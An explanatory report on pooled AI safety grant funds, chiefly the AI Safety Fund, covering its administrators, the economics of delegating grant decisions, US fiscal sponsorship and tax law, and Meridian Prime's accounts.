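# Neutral intermediaries that administer jointly funded AI safety grants

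## Pooled grant funds and the bodies that run them

A pooled fund is money from several funders, spent as one budget under one set of rules. Philanthropists have used pooled funds for problems too large for one donor, such as climate change and world hunger. Devex's *What are philanthropy collaboratives and why do megadonors like them* put the number of collaborative funds, a slightly broader category, at more than 200 worldwide. In AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, some of the donors make the product under study. Companies that build the most capable AI models join philanthropists in paying outsiders to look for dangers in those models, a complication that is mostly absent from hunger relief.

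The administrator of a pooled fund is the organisation that runs it from day to day. It issues calls for proposals, organises reviews, signs contracts, sends payments and collects reports. A neutral intermediary is an administrator that is neither one of the funders nor under their control.

The main example in the field is the AI Safety Fund (AISF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 25 October 2023 with more than $10 million in funding (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives a later figure of $12 million. The eight named funders are those four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The founding announcement listed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, instead of Schmidt Sciences. The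 fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, a US non-profit. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry body that the same four companies founded in 2023. It later admitted Amazon and Meta, neither of which is a named funder of the AISF. According to the FMF's *Our mission*, it is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues; charities come under 501(c)(3). Representatives of the member companies make up its board, and the companies' fees pay for its work developing safety practices, supporting research and sharing information about threats. Members commit to at least three years of financial support. The FMF says it does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, a quarter of the $12 million it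 gives as the size of the AISF.

### One dollar, from funder to research group

When one of the four companies funds research through the AISF, the process has seven steps: contribution, custody, call for proposals, review, contract, payment and report.

A funder that contributes to a pooled fund gives up some control over how the money is spent. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Exploring the power of pooled funds in the UK funding* includes this in its working definition, under which several funders contribute and "delegate grantmaking authority into a separate entity". The company's money mixes with the Packard Foundation's, so nobody can say afterwards whose money paid for which project unless a funder has restricted its gift to a named purpose. Not all joint giving involves delegating these decisions. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Topic Brief Collaboratives* (2021) also covers collaboratives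 with a single integrated strategy, in which the lead funder typically keeps the decisions. Contributing to a pooled fund can also help funders meet their own commitments. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum counted the AISF towards a pledge its members had made at the White House earlier in 2023 to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

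A pooled fund's money needs a bank account and a legal owner. For the AISF, that owner was Meridian Prime, a separate charity with links to the Meridian Institute. Choosing grants is a separate job, and a fund can fairly easily hire an existing organization to hold the money. Philp (2011) calls the choice of vehicle "straightforward", since a community foundation, a financial services firm or an intermediary can supply both the underlying charity and the paperwork. Researchers, though, may see only the name of the organization holding the money. When the University of California, Santa Cruz, passed an AISF call on to its staff, its notice, *Open call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund awards* (2024), listed Meridian Prime as "Funder" and did not mention the companies.

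The AISF began without an open request for proposals (RFP). Its first grants, totaling $4 million, went to 12 recipients that the administrator had approached ("solicited grantees" in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). Open RFPs followed in November and December 2024. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of a year or less, and gave applicants nine weeks, from 18 November to 20 January. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, had a lower maximum of $500,000 and gave applicants about six and a half weeks.

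A call for proposals limits the research a fund can support. Both of these calls were for research on deployed versions of frontier models, meaning roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A group that wanted to study a model a company had not yet deployed was therefore outside the fund's scope. Meridian Prime also asked applicants whether it could show their proposals to other philanthropists, so a strong applicant could get money from outside the pool.

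Review narrows the field. Meridian Prime listed eight criteria for its evaluators:

- impact
- feasibility
- relevance to frontier models
- plans for feedback from other researchers
- technical qualifications
- ethics
- equity
- open access to the results, with room for exceptions where openness could do harm

In 2023, the plan was to have an advisory committee support the work, with members drawn from independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Such committees of outside experts advise on priorities or grants but need not have the final vote. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the open calls drew more than 100 proposals and that 11 won grants, a success rate of at most about one in nine. The 11 grants totaled over $5.2 million and averaged some $475,000, compared with about $333,000 in the invited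 round. The last deadline was 31 January 2025, but the awards came only in November, after the fund had changed hands.

The grant contract is between the research group and the organisation that holds the money. The funders are normally not parties to it, so a company's money reaches the researcher on that organisation's terms. Meridian Prime published a template of its grant agreement with each call and required applicants to confirm in advance that they could sign it. Applicants also had to be eligible under the AISF's conflict-of-interest policy, which specified which ties people must disclose and which ties bar them from deciding on a grant or receiving one.

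The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that makes AI safety grants, typically pays a lump sum. For larger projects that run over several years, it may pay in instalments, each of which depends on the group reaching and reporting its previous milestones (Foresight Institute, *Guidelines and Policies*, 2025). A lump sum leaves the grantmaker with little control if a project drifts, while instalments leave researchers at risk of losing funding if the grantmaker changes its mind or closes halfway through. Foresight also limits overhead, the share of a grant that goes to the host institution's general costs, to 10% of direct research costs.

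The last step is reporting. Under Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), grantees submit bi-annual reports on their spending and results, measured against the milestones agreed at the start. The administrator then has to account to the funders for the whole pool. For the public, the research matters more than these reports. One AISF grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, that measures how well an AI model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio has made it available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. As of the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, these were still awaiting a check on whether publishing them would help an attacker.

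### Who holds, who chooses, who answers

This route can involve several kinds of body, which outsiders easily confuse because they all pass on other people's money. Two are worth knowing about besides the administrator.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and legally controls money for a project without charitable status. Inside Philanthropy's *What is a Philanthropic Intermediary?* explains that this arrangement lets a young group take tax-deductible donations before it has set up a charity. The project usually decides what work to do, and the sponsor is legally responsible for it.

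A regrantor is a person with a budget to award as grants on their own judgment. Regranting is the wider practice of passing money to another body or person, who chooses the final recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Tallinn and other donors, uses a similar arrangement, but its "Recommenders" advise on other people's money instead of awarding a budget of their own. In a round in the second half of 2024, on hardware that could verify compliance with rules on AI, four recommenders proposed grants for Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson to fund. Two of the four agreed to be identified in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024).

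Three questions separate the roles. The answers below are the usual ones, and particular agreements depart from them.

| | Who holds the money? | Who chooses the grants? | Who answers for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund (the pot itself) | One host, on behalf of all the funders | Whoever the funders have given the choice to | The host and the administrator, often the same body |
| Administrator | The administrator or a linked charity | Its staff, a committee or the funders, depending on the agreement | The administrator, to the funders |
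| Fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | Usually the sponsored project, within limits the sponsor sets | The sponsor, in law |
| Regrantor | Usually the organisation that supplied the budget | The regrantor | That organisation in law; the regrantor by reputation |

The pooled fund's row differs in kind from the rest because a fund is a pot of money with rules attached. The definition in JustFund's *Meeting an Urgent Moment* leaves open whether a foundation, an intermediary or a fiscal sponsor manages it. The AISF, for example, kept its name and list of funders when its administrator changed.

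One organisation can also fill several roles at once. NEO Philanthropy, a US intermediary for social justice and human rights, hosts collaborative funds, acts as fiscal sponsor to non-profits, and advises both non-profits and donors. This is not improper, but it means that the label "intermediary" leaves all three questions open, and that an organisation may both advise a group and help decide on its funding. Conversely, one role can be spread over two organisations. In its notice of the first grants, the Frontier Model Forum named the administrator once as Meridian Prime and once as the Meridian Institute.

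### What "neutral" can mean

Administrators of pooled funds like to describe themselves as neutral or independent, and the words cover at least three different claims.

An administrator can be neutral in the sense that it has no stake in the results. This matters more for the AISF than for most funds, because its grants pay for tests of whether commercial models could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A bad result could cost the model's maker sales or make regulation more likely. An administrator that sells no models and has no owners who sell them does not have that particular interest.

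Neutrality can also mean that the funders do not control the administrator: they cannot appoint or dismiss its directors or overrule its grant decisions. Funders with no vote still have some influence, because they can take their next contract elsewhere. In a weaker sense, neutrality means only that no single funder runs the pooled fund, which is probably what Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors has in mind when it offers collaboratives a neutral "home". This is useful to competing companies, and an association they all own together can provide it, but such an arrangement offers little reassurance to a researcher whose findings would embarrass the whole industry.

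The remaining claim is that the administrator does not fund its own projects, friends or former colleagues ahead of better applicants. This is hard to judge from outside in a small field. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, whose earlier AISF work produced the virus and bacteria tests, are both among the 11 grantees of the second round. That could be favouritism, but a fair reviewer would also lean towards groups that had already delivered, so the repeat grants are weak evidence either way.

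A body can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a university that runs a safety fund for several AI companies might sell no models and give the companies no seats on its governing board. But its own computer scientists will want to apply for grants, and other applicants will wonder whether the university favors its own researchers.

Meridian did well on control, at least formally. It belonged to none of the funders, and both calls from late 2024 stated that "The AISF is independent of its funders" and promised that criticizing the funders would not rule a proposal out. That promise does not settle how much weight the company experts on the advisory committee carried, which depends on their decision rights, meaning who could set the agenda and who could screen, recommend, veto or approve proposals.

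The FMF's position is nearly the opposite. Its annual report lists six board members, one from each member company, and four of those companies paid into the AISF. The four philanthropic funders have no seat. Some of the fund's funders therefore control its current administrator, so the FMF is not a neutral intermediary. Through its members, it also has a stake in what the research finds. It may be less likely than the imaginary university to have preferred grantees, because it has no professors of its own who might apply.

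## Why funders hire a third party

Each of the AISF's eight funders could have made its own research grants. When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced the fund, it argued that rapid progress in AI called for new academic safety research and that the debate would benefit from "a wider range of voices and perspectives". This explains why the companies wanted to fund outsiders, but the FMF gave no reason for having Meridian administer the grants.

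Other funders, and the consultants who study them, say a third party can save on contracts, supply staff, provide a charity to take the money, keep competitors at a distance from each other and make the research more credible. Only credibility clearly requires an administrator that the funders do not control.

### Fewer contracts

Suppose all eight funders had wanted to support all 11 projects in the AISF's second round. Without an administrator, each funder would have had to sign an agreement with each grantee, for a total of 88 (8 × 11). An administrator reduces that to 19 (8 + 11), because each funder and each grantee signs only once, with the administrator. The round was worth a little over $5.2 million, so the 88 agreements would have averaged about $59,000 each. Each research group would also have had eight sets of terms to follow.

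If every funder has an agreement with every grantee, F funders and G grantees need F × G agreements. An administrator cuts this to F + G, and the reduction grows quickly as funders and grantees are added. The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has 16 named backers and has supported more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Connecting every backer to every project would take at least 960 agreements. With the institute, a government body and one of the 16 backers, as administrator, 60 projects would need about 75.

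An administrator complicates very small collaborations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory study that the FMF is funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, to test whether an AI model helps novices carry out biological procedures. Two funders and one research group need two agreements, and an administrator would raise that to three.

The figure of 88 also overstates how many agreements an administrator saves, because it assumes that every funder backs every project. If the AISF's funders had divided the 11 projects among themselves, they would have needed only 11 agreements. Alternatively, seven of them could have given their money to the eighth, perhaps the Packard Foundation, for a total of 7 + 11 = 18 agreements. The arithmetic therefore supports having a hub, but one of the funders can fill that role.

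Some agreements are also harder to administer than others. Ganguli and McArthur (2024), in *Strengthening and Supporting the Enabling Infrastructure for Collaborative Funds*, report that many host organisations would like a single standard agreement for all the donors to a fund, to cut errors and legal costs. If eight donors each insist on their own terms, the administrator takes on much of the work that pooling should have saved.

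### Staff and a charitable home

Many donors do not want to employ grantmakers. *Collaboratives as a Philanthropic Asset Class* (Dalal, Dasher Tripp and Powell, 2026) quotes Tegan Acton, a co-founder of the philanthropic group Wildcard Giving, as saying that a pooled fund let the group support grassroots organisations "without having to staff up". The fund gives money to more than 250 organisations. Bridgespan (2021), a consultancy for non-profits and donors, made the same point about newly wealthy families who start giving before they have built a foundation. Both sources are advisers with a professional interest in pooled funds, but the reason is plausible, since someone had to read the AISF's 100-odd proposals, on subjects from biosecurity to synthetic content.

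A lack of grantmaking staff is a better explanation for some of the AI Safety Fund's funders than for others. Jaan Tallinn is an individual, while the Packard Foundation is an established grantmaker. The companies employ plenty of people who can judge a proposal on AI safety, but they are more likely to lack staff to run a call for proposals, check a university's paperwork and chase late reports.

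Even funders with large grantmaking staffs hire intermediaries. In 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative on AI's effects on society. The MacArthur Foundation reported that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors would be the initiative's fiscal sponsor, manage a pooled fund and hire a small staff, starting with an executive director. The ten foundations also planned to make their own grants alongside the pool. They presumably lacked people whose main job was the joint programme.

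A third party may also have a review system that would take a funder years to copy. Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which would regrant it for research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. The resulting programme came to $10.9 million, according to the NSF. Open Philanthropy had its own AI grantmakers, so it probably chose the NSF for its reviewers and its reach among academics.

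It matters that the third party is a charity because gifts to a business league such as the FMF do not count as charitable donations under US tax law. A private foundation that gives to a business league must also do more to check how the league spends the money. Meridian Prime is a charity, so the Packard and McGovern foundations avoided that extra work. The companies needed a charity less, since they can pay for research out of ordinary budgets. A charity that holds the money does not have to choose the grants.

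### Distance between competitors

The AISF's four company funders sell competing models. If all of them read every application, Google might learn of a promising attack on OpenAI's model before OpenAI could defend against it. Each would also have a reason to steer money towards research on its rivals' weaknesses. A third-party administrator can keep the applications from the funders.

Competition law is another consideration. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, observe that when firms in the same industry delegate decisions to one agent, the law forbids them to cooperate explicitly. Their main examples come from wholesale trade, where several manufacturers sell through one broker and joint decisions could easily turn into price-fixing. Jointly paying for safety tests is very different from this kind of trade.

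The four companies could also already meet through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF reports that its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Companies willing to share this information have less need for an intermediary than companies that meet only as competitors.

A stronger argument for distance is that the effects of individual vetoes accumulate. Suppose that each of the eight funders could veto any grant, and that each would independently block a given critical proposal with probability 0.1. The proposal would survive all eight with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43, compared with 0.9 if a single decision-maker had the same chance of blocking it. Together the funders would block more than half of critical proposals, even though none of them is especially hostile to criticism.

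Correlation between the vetoes changes the result a great deal:

| Who objects to what, with each funder's veto at 0.1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| All eight object to exactly the same proposals | 0.90 |
| The four companies object as one, the four philanthropists independently | 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 |
| All eight object independently | 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43 |
| No two funders ever object to the same proposal | 1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.20 |

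If each competing company objected only to studies of its own model, the result could be close to the bottom row. Companies would object together to research that embarrassed the whole industry, which would move the result up the table, but 0.1 is probably too low for such research.

The veto does more damage than the number of funders. If it took five of the eight to block a grant, and they still decided independently, they would stop fewer than one critical proposal in 2,000. Funders can adopt that rule without hiring anyone. Hiring an administrator also does not guarantee the 0.9 chance of approval. Even without formal vetoes, an administrator anxious to keep all eight funders happy would turn down whatever any one of them would have vetoed, and the proposal's chance would return to 0.43.

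### Credibility, or why obedience can be a fault

*Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes two reasons to delegate. The paper is about the European Union, but the distinction also applies well to funders who hire a third party. The first reason is efficiency. The delegate has more time or expertise, and is a good agent if it does what its principal, the party delegating the task, would have wanted. The second is credibility. The principal expects to be tempted to break a promise later, so it gives the decision to a trustee that will not take its orders. For example, a government that wants people to believe it will keep inflation low lets an independent central bank set interest rates. The arrangement would be pointless if ministers could overrule the bank before an election.

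An administrator handles contracts, payments and reports as the funders' agent, so they can reasonably expect it to follow their instructions on these tasks. Deciding whether to fund a critic is different, because a company might sincerely promise to pay for research that finds fault with its models, then change its mind two years later, a week before a launch. Researchers can foresee this, so they have more reason to trust the promise if the company cannot go back on it.

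Meridian Prime promised applicants the kind of independence a trustee has. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also called the fund's administration independent, while describing its mission as "aligned with the mandate of the Frontier Model Forum". Both descriptions can be true, because a trustee also serves a purpose set by someone else. But this independence is worth less if the funders can redefine the purpose whenever they dislike a decision.

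OpenAI gave a fuller account of its reasons in February 2026, when it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. The reasons in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* are partly about efficiency, because the UK AI Security Institute already had a grantmaking process under way and many expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI also stated that its money would not influence selection and would only pay for more of the vetted projects. This is a relatively strong commitment, because a funder that joins after the reviews has little chance to influence them. Such a funder can still choose which fund to join and whether to give again. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant, so OpenAI has two outside bodies between itself and the researchers.

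Principals sometimes constrain their trustees. Franchino (2002) tested Majone's distinction on 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the European Commission. Surprisingly, legal constraints on the Commission were generally more associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. EU legislators are not AI companies, but the finding suggests that funders who delegate for credibility may still limit what the administrator can do. For example, the AISF's restriction to deployed models would have bound even a fully independent administrator.

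The European Commission was becoming more political, which made its commitments less credible, so Majone (2000) proposed handing more of its powers to independent agencies.

### Who really decides

An administrator can have the final vote and still not make the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Whether someone with formal authority also has real authority depends on information.

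In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise its own probability by working harder, which it would rather avoid. Their interests partly overlap. When the principal has formal authority, it picks its own favourite project if it is informed. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves the agent's proposal, because an uninformed choice would probably be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

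Delegation reverses the positions, so an informed agent picks its own favourite and the principal cannot overrule it. When only the principal is informed, it suggests a project and the agent adopts it. Suppose the AISF's administrator has the final vote and can judge a technical proposal unaided with probability 0.3, while the companies' experts can do so with probability 0.9. If the two probabilities are independent, the experts' suggestion decides the outcome in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases. The administrator's own judgment decides it in 30%, and in the remaining 7% neither can judge the proposal. These figures are invented, but the AISF did plan to put experts from AI companies on its advisory committee, and its subject was the companies' own products.

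Aghion and Tirole also predict that principals will keep the decisions they know most about, which they connect with a firm's "core competencies". If so, AI companies should be more willing to delegate the choice of grants in mathematics than in tests of frontier models. OpenAI's account of the Alignment Project fits this prediction. OpenAI says the leading companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of research, and the fund's topics include computational complexity, economic theory and cognitive science. The AISF is harder to explain, because the companies gave up formal control in the area they knew best. Under the model, that makes sense only if they valued credibility above control or expected to keep much of the control anyway.

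In the model, an agent also usually gains real authority when several principals share the benefit of checking its work, because each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. Eight funders may well read the administrator's reports less closely than one would. This is less likely for a company whose own AI model is under test, since it would bear most of the embarrassment.

Aghion and Tirole suggest another use for an intermediary. If a company's owners delegate to a manager whose aims lie between theirs and the workers', they limit how badly the workers can expect to fare, which gives workers more reason to join and show initiative. A research group deciding whether to spend weeks on a proposal is in a similar position. It may not trust a company to judge work on that company's own model, but it may trust a body that cares about both the funders and the field.

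This depends on what the administrator wants, which probably includes another contract. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, several principals each reward one agent according to results, and the agent responds only to the total reward. The pressures on the administrator therefore cancel out if a study would annoy one company and please its rivals equally, but add up if it would embarrass all of them. An administrator hoping for renewal has the most reason to be timid about research that all the companies dislike.

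Their main results are that the principals' combined rewards bring about the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but that principals who act separately generally get a worse action than they could have agreed on together. The exception is when full cooperation would have got them the ideal action at the ideal cost. A pooled fund with one contract and one set of rules helps by making eight principals act more like one. This benefits the funders, but the model doesn't include the public, which might want the embarrassing study.

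There is some evidence of these pressures in ordinary philanthropy. Ganguli and McArthur found that donors tend to treat host organisations as vendors, which drives the hosts to compete on price, and that a single donor sometimes has outsized influence over a fund. They recommend a written agreement on who decides what, but this cannot stop an administrator from guessing what a large donor would like. Donors can also have influence through job prospects, not just the administrator's budget. In another paper from 1986, Bernheim and Whinston give the example of a regulator who retires into a lucrative job in the industry. Similarly, a programme officer at an AI safety fund may hope to work for one of the companies.

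### The case against hiring one

An administrator charges a fee, but direct giving also costs money, which is easier to overlook because it is spent through the funders' own payrolls and legal departments. This argument for hiring an administrator is persuasive for eight funders who want to share 11 projects, but much less so for a company that wants to support two laboratories it already knows. Ganguli and McArthur report that critics of pooled funds see them as gatekeepers that divert money from the people who do the work. Many donors seem to share this view. Leaders of pooled funds told Bridgespan that donors' preference for giving directly was one of the things holding their funds back.

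Delay is a more serious objection in a field that moves as fast as AI. The AISF took about 25 months from its launch to award grants from an open call. Applicants to the cybersecurity call waited about ten months after the deadline, for projects that could last a year at most. Meridian's closure caused part of this delay, and a company choosing grants alone might also have been slow. But funders who depend on an outside body risk its closure, and host organisations often lack capacity. Ganguli and McArthur cite a survey in which 86% of fiscal sponsors had turned projects away, as late as three years into the pandemic, and 55% had too few staff for the projects they sponsored. Funders can avoid some of the delay by joining a programme that is already running, as OpenAI did, but they then have to accept its agenda.

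The third objection is that an outside administrator will make worse technical judgments. People at the companies know which tests their own teams have already run and which proposed attacks no longer work. An administrator without that knowledge may pay for work that is already obsolete. It can ask the companies' experts, but that gives them some of the real authority it was supposed to hold. The better reply is to hire technical staff or pay independent reviewers. In the example above, raising the administrator's chance of judging a proposal unaided from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the share of cases that the companies' experts settle from 63% to 27%. This costs money, and it strengthens the first objection. Funders who want only help with paperwork have no reason to pay for it, but it is probably worthwhile for those who want researchers to believe that the companies are not choosing their own critics.

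## Who holds the money and on what legal terms

Even a technically expert administrator needs the legal power to pay for a study that one of its funders does not want done. In the United States, the charity that holds the money normally has that power, because donors give up ownership when they make a gift. Most of the relevant rules come from tax law and predate the AI industry by decades.

### Why the charity has to be in control

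Many foundations and government agencies fund only organisations with 501(c)(3) status, so groups without it turn to a charity that has it, called a fiscal sponsor. Colvin (1993), in *Fiscal Sponsorship*, objects to the older term, "fiscal agency". An agent takes orders from a principal, so the term wrongly implies that the project is in charge. The arrangement is legal only if the charity directs the project.

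The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets charities fund organisations that are not charities. Under its *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the charity must fund only specific projects that further its own charitable purposes, keep control and discretion over the use of the money, and keep records showing that the money served those purposes.

Control matters because the IRS disregards an intermediary that has no control over the money it passes on. If a company gives a charity $500,000 on the understanding that the charity will pass it to a named start-up, the IRS treats the charity as a "conduit" and the company as having paid the start-up directly, so the company cannot claim a charitable deduction. The charity risks more than the donor, because it can lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201520013* (2015) revoked the exemption of a charity that had acted as a conduit for a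 foreign organisation, and gifts to that charity were not deductible.

Funders who dictate every grant endanger their own tax treatment, but this does little to protect researchers when the named recipient is a university, because a company could have deducted a direct gift to the university anyway. Funders may also give advice, as long as the charity is free to ignore it. Colvin compares the arrangement with a donor-advised fund, in which the donor recommends recipients and the charity makes the final choice. A charity that accepted every recommendation would have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but very little real authority.

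### Inside the sponsor or outside it

Colvin sets out six models of sponsorship, labelled A to F. According to Northeastern University School of Law (2025), Models A and C are the most common. A hypothetical case can illustrate the difference. Three engineers want to build a test of whether AI models help with cyberattacks, but have no charity of their own.

Under Model A, the sponsor takes the project in-house. The engineers become its employees or volunteers, and it pays their suppliers directly. Under Model C, the engineers keep their own company or partnership, and the sponsor makes grants to it. Colvin considers Model C the easier one to get wrong, because the two sides often fail to notice that the sponsor is making a grant of its own. A proper Model C relationship has seven steps:

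1. The engineers send the sponsor a written request that describes the project.
2. The sponsor checks that the project is charitable and fits its own purposes.
3. The sponsor's board approves the project, before anyone asks donors for money.
4. The sponsor and the engineers sign a grant agreement.
5. Either side, or both, raises money, telling donors in writing that the sponsor keeps control of it.
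6. The sponsor records each gift as its own income and pays it out as a grant.
7. The engineers report regularly on their spending and progress.

If the engineers had already won a foundation grant before looking for a charity to receive it, the charity would have had little left to decide. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects*, the foundation should name the sponsoring charity as its grantee and restrict the grant to the project's purposes, but should not require the charity to pay the engineers' company. Apparently even some large, well-known funders get this wrong.

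| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the project | Part of the sponsor | Separate from the sponsor |
| Employer of the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Owner of equipment and results | The sponsor | Normally the project |
| Who answers for debts and accidents | The sponsor | Mainly the project |

The result of an AI safety grant could be a set of prompts about bacterial weapons, and whoever owns it decides who may see it. For most charities, ownership of the results concerns copyright in a film or a report.

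The AISF was closest to Model A. It was a programme of Meridian Prime, and the research groups were ordinary grantees. Meridian Prime's board therefore had final legal responsibility for the AISF and legal control of its money, whether or not the directors knew much about AI. By 2025 the board had eight unpaid directors, including Christie Todd Whitman, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

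### What a donor can still insist on

A sponsor with complete discretion could raise money for the engineers' test and spend it on a theatre festival. Colvin sees some contradiction between federal tax law, which emphasises the sponsor's discretion, and state charity law, which emphasises its promises to donors.

A sponsor can resolve this by promising nothing and warning everyone in writing that it may spend the money on any of its charitable purposes, but few donors would find that attractive. The alternative is to hold the money as restricted funds, which the sponsor may spend only on the purpose the donor named. The sponsor then shows its discretion by approving the project in advance and keeping the right to withdraw the money if the engineers fail to do the work and give it to a team that can. If no other team can finish the job, the doctrine of cy pres requires the sponsor to spend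 the money on a purpose as close to the donor's intention as possible.

A charity's board can lift a restriction it imposed itself, but it generally needs the donor's consent or a court's approval to lift one that a donor imposed. A charity also cannot borrow from restricted gifts to pay its general running costs, even if it is in financial trouble. Nonprofit Issues' *Can restricted gifts be used for general operating expenses?* cites the head of a Philadelphia hospital system who went to prison for spending scholarship and research gifts on running the hospitals before they went bankrupt.

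The purpose that donors set for an AI safety fund limits which research the administrator can pay for. Money restricted to "AI safety research" can pay for a study that embarrasses any of the funders, but money restricted to "research on misuse of AI by terrorists" could not pay for a study of whether a company had broken its own safety commitments. A funder can therefore rule out whole areas of criticism without interfering in a grant decision. Tax law allows this because the charity still chooses the recipients.

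### Why a foundation would rather pay a charity

A private foundation, such as the Packard Foundation, can pay a public charity without much formality. If it pays most other kinds of organisation, it must exercise what the tax code calls expenditure responsibility, which the IRS explains in *IRC Section 4945(h)*. Before making the grant, the foundation must look into the recipient's history and managers. An officer of the recipient must then sign a commitment to repay any misspent money, report every year, make its books available, and spend none of the grant on lobbying or elections. The foundation must also collect the recipient's reports and report on the grant to the IRS.

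Failing any one of these requirements makes the grant taxable. One foundation left a grant off its annual return and put it on an amended return after the deadline, and the IRS still ruled that it had failed. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the grant may also no longer count towards the minimum a private foundation must pay out, which can lead to more penalty taxes.

Business leagues such as the FMF exist to promote their members' common business interest, and may lobby for it, so they don't qualify as charities. A foundation can still pay one for charitable work if it follows the required procedure, which adds some work. Companies may be able to deduct their payments to a business league as business expenses.

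Siviq, a site that republishes US tax data, lists Meridian Prime as a public charity under section 509(a)(2) of the tax code, a class that foundations can fund without expenditure responsibility. Meridian Prime was also in its first five years, when a new charity does not yet have to pass the numerical test of public support. The test might have been harder to pass later, because it leaves out gifts from many large donors and the AISF had only eight funders.

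### The AI Safety Fund's books

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists a grant of $1,000,000 to Meridian Prime Inc for the "AI Safety Fund", the largest of the 22 grants in the return. The payer was the non-profit that governs the OpenAI group, since renamed the OpenAI Foundation, so this part of the companies' money came from a charity. The non-profit gave almost five times as much directly to research bodies that year. Its "Superalignment" programme made 14 grants, mostly to universities, totalling about $4.9 million.

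Cause IQ's profile *Meridian Prime*, which draws on other organisations' filings, lists a second $1 million for the AISF, from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Meridian Prime's own accounts show the total it received but not who gave it.

| Meridian Prime, year to September 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $12,862,406 |
| Investment income | $238,234 |
| Expenses | $1,894,303 |
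| Cash at the end of the year | $10,724,001 |
| Money others owed to it | $2,506,057 |
| Money it owed to others | $2,023,721 |
| Net assets with donor restrictions | $11,085,223 |
| Net assets without donor restrictions | $121,114 |

Siviq takes these figures from the prior-year columns of Meridian Prime's final return, whose preparers had lost access to its accounting system. The totals agree with one another, but that is only weak evidence that they are correct.

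Meridian Prime seems to have held almost no money before the AISF arrived. Its surplus for the year equaled its year-end net assets of $11,206,337, so it had started the year with none. It dated from 2022 and had previously filed only the electronic postcard that the IRS accepts from very small charities.

Some of the money may not have belonged to the AISF. Contributions were about $860,000 more than the $12 million the FMF gives as the fund's size. Meridian Prime's final return describes its work as "fiscal donorship services", presumably a mistake for fiscal sponsorship, alongside a donor fund for AI safety. Rockefeller Foundation's *Meridian Prime Inc* records a grant of $211,582 for financing regional food systems. That grant began in November 2024, too late for these accounts, but it shows that Meridian Prime held money for purposes unrelated to AI.

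Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave Meridian Prime $1 million, but the terms of this gift are less clear. Cause IQ lists it as general support and had recorded it by 21 September 2024. Meridian Prime reported no contributions in earlier years, so the gift probably falls within this one. If it was unrestricted, Meridian Prime had used up most of it by the end of September. It may instead have been a vaguely labelled contribution to the AISF.

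Meridian Prime's accounts show no grants paid or owed, so it had not yet recorded the AISF's first round of $4 million as grants. They also show no salaries, so someone else, most likely the Meridian Institute, must have employed the people who did the work. Meridian Prime had apparently not paid for that work, because the $2.0 million it owed was slightly more than its expenses for the whole year.

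The last two lines of the table matter most for judging how secure the administrator was. Only about 1% of Meridian Prime's net assets, $121,114, was free of donor restrictions. That would have covered 23 days of spending at that year's rate. A six-month reserve would have required about $947,000, nearly eight times as much.

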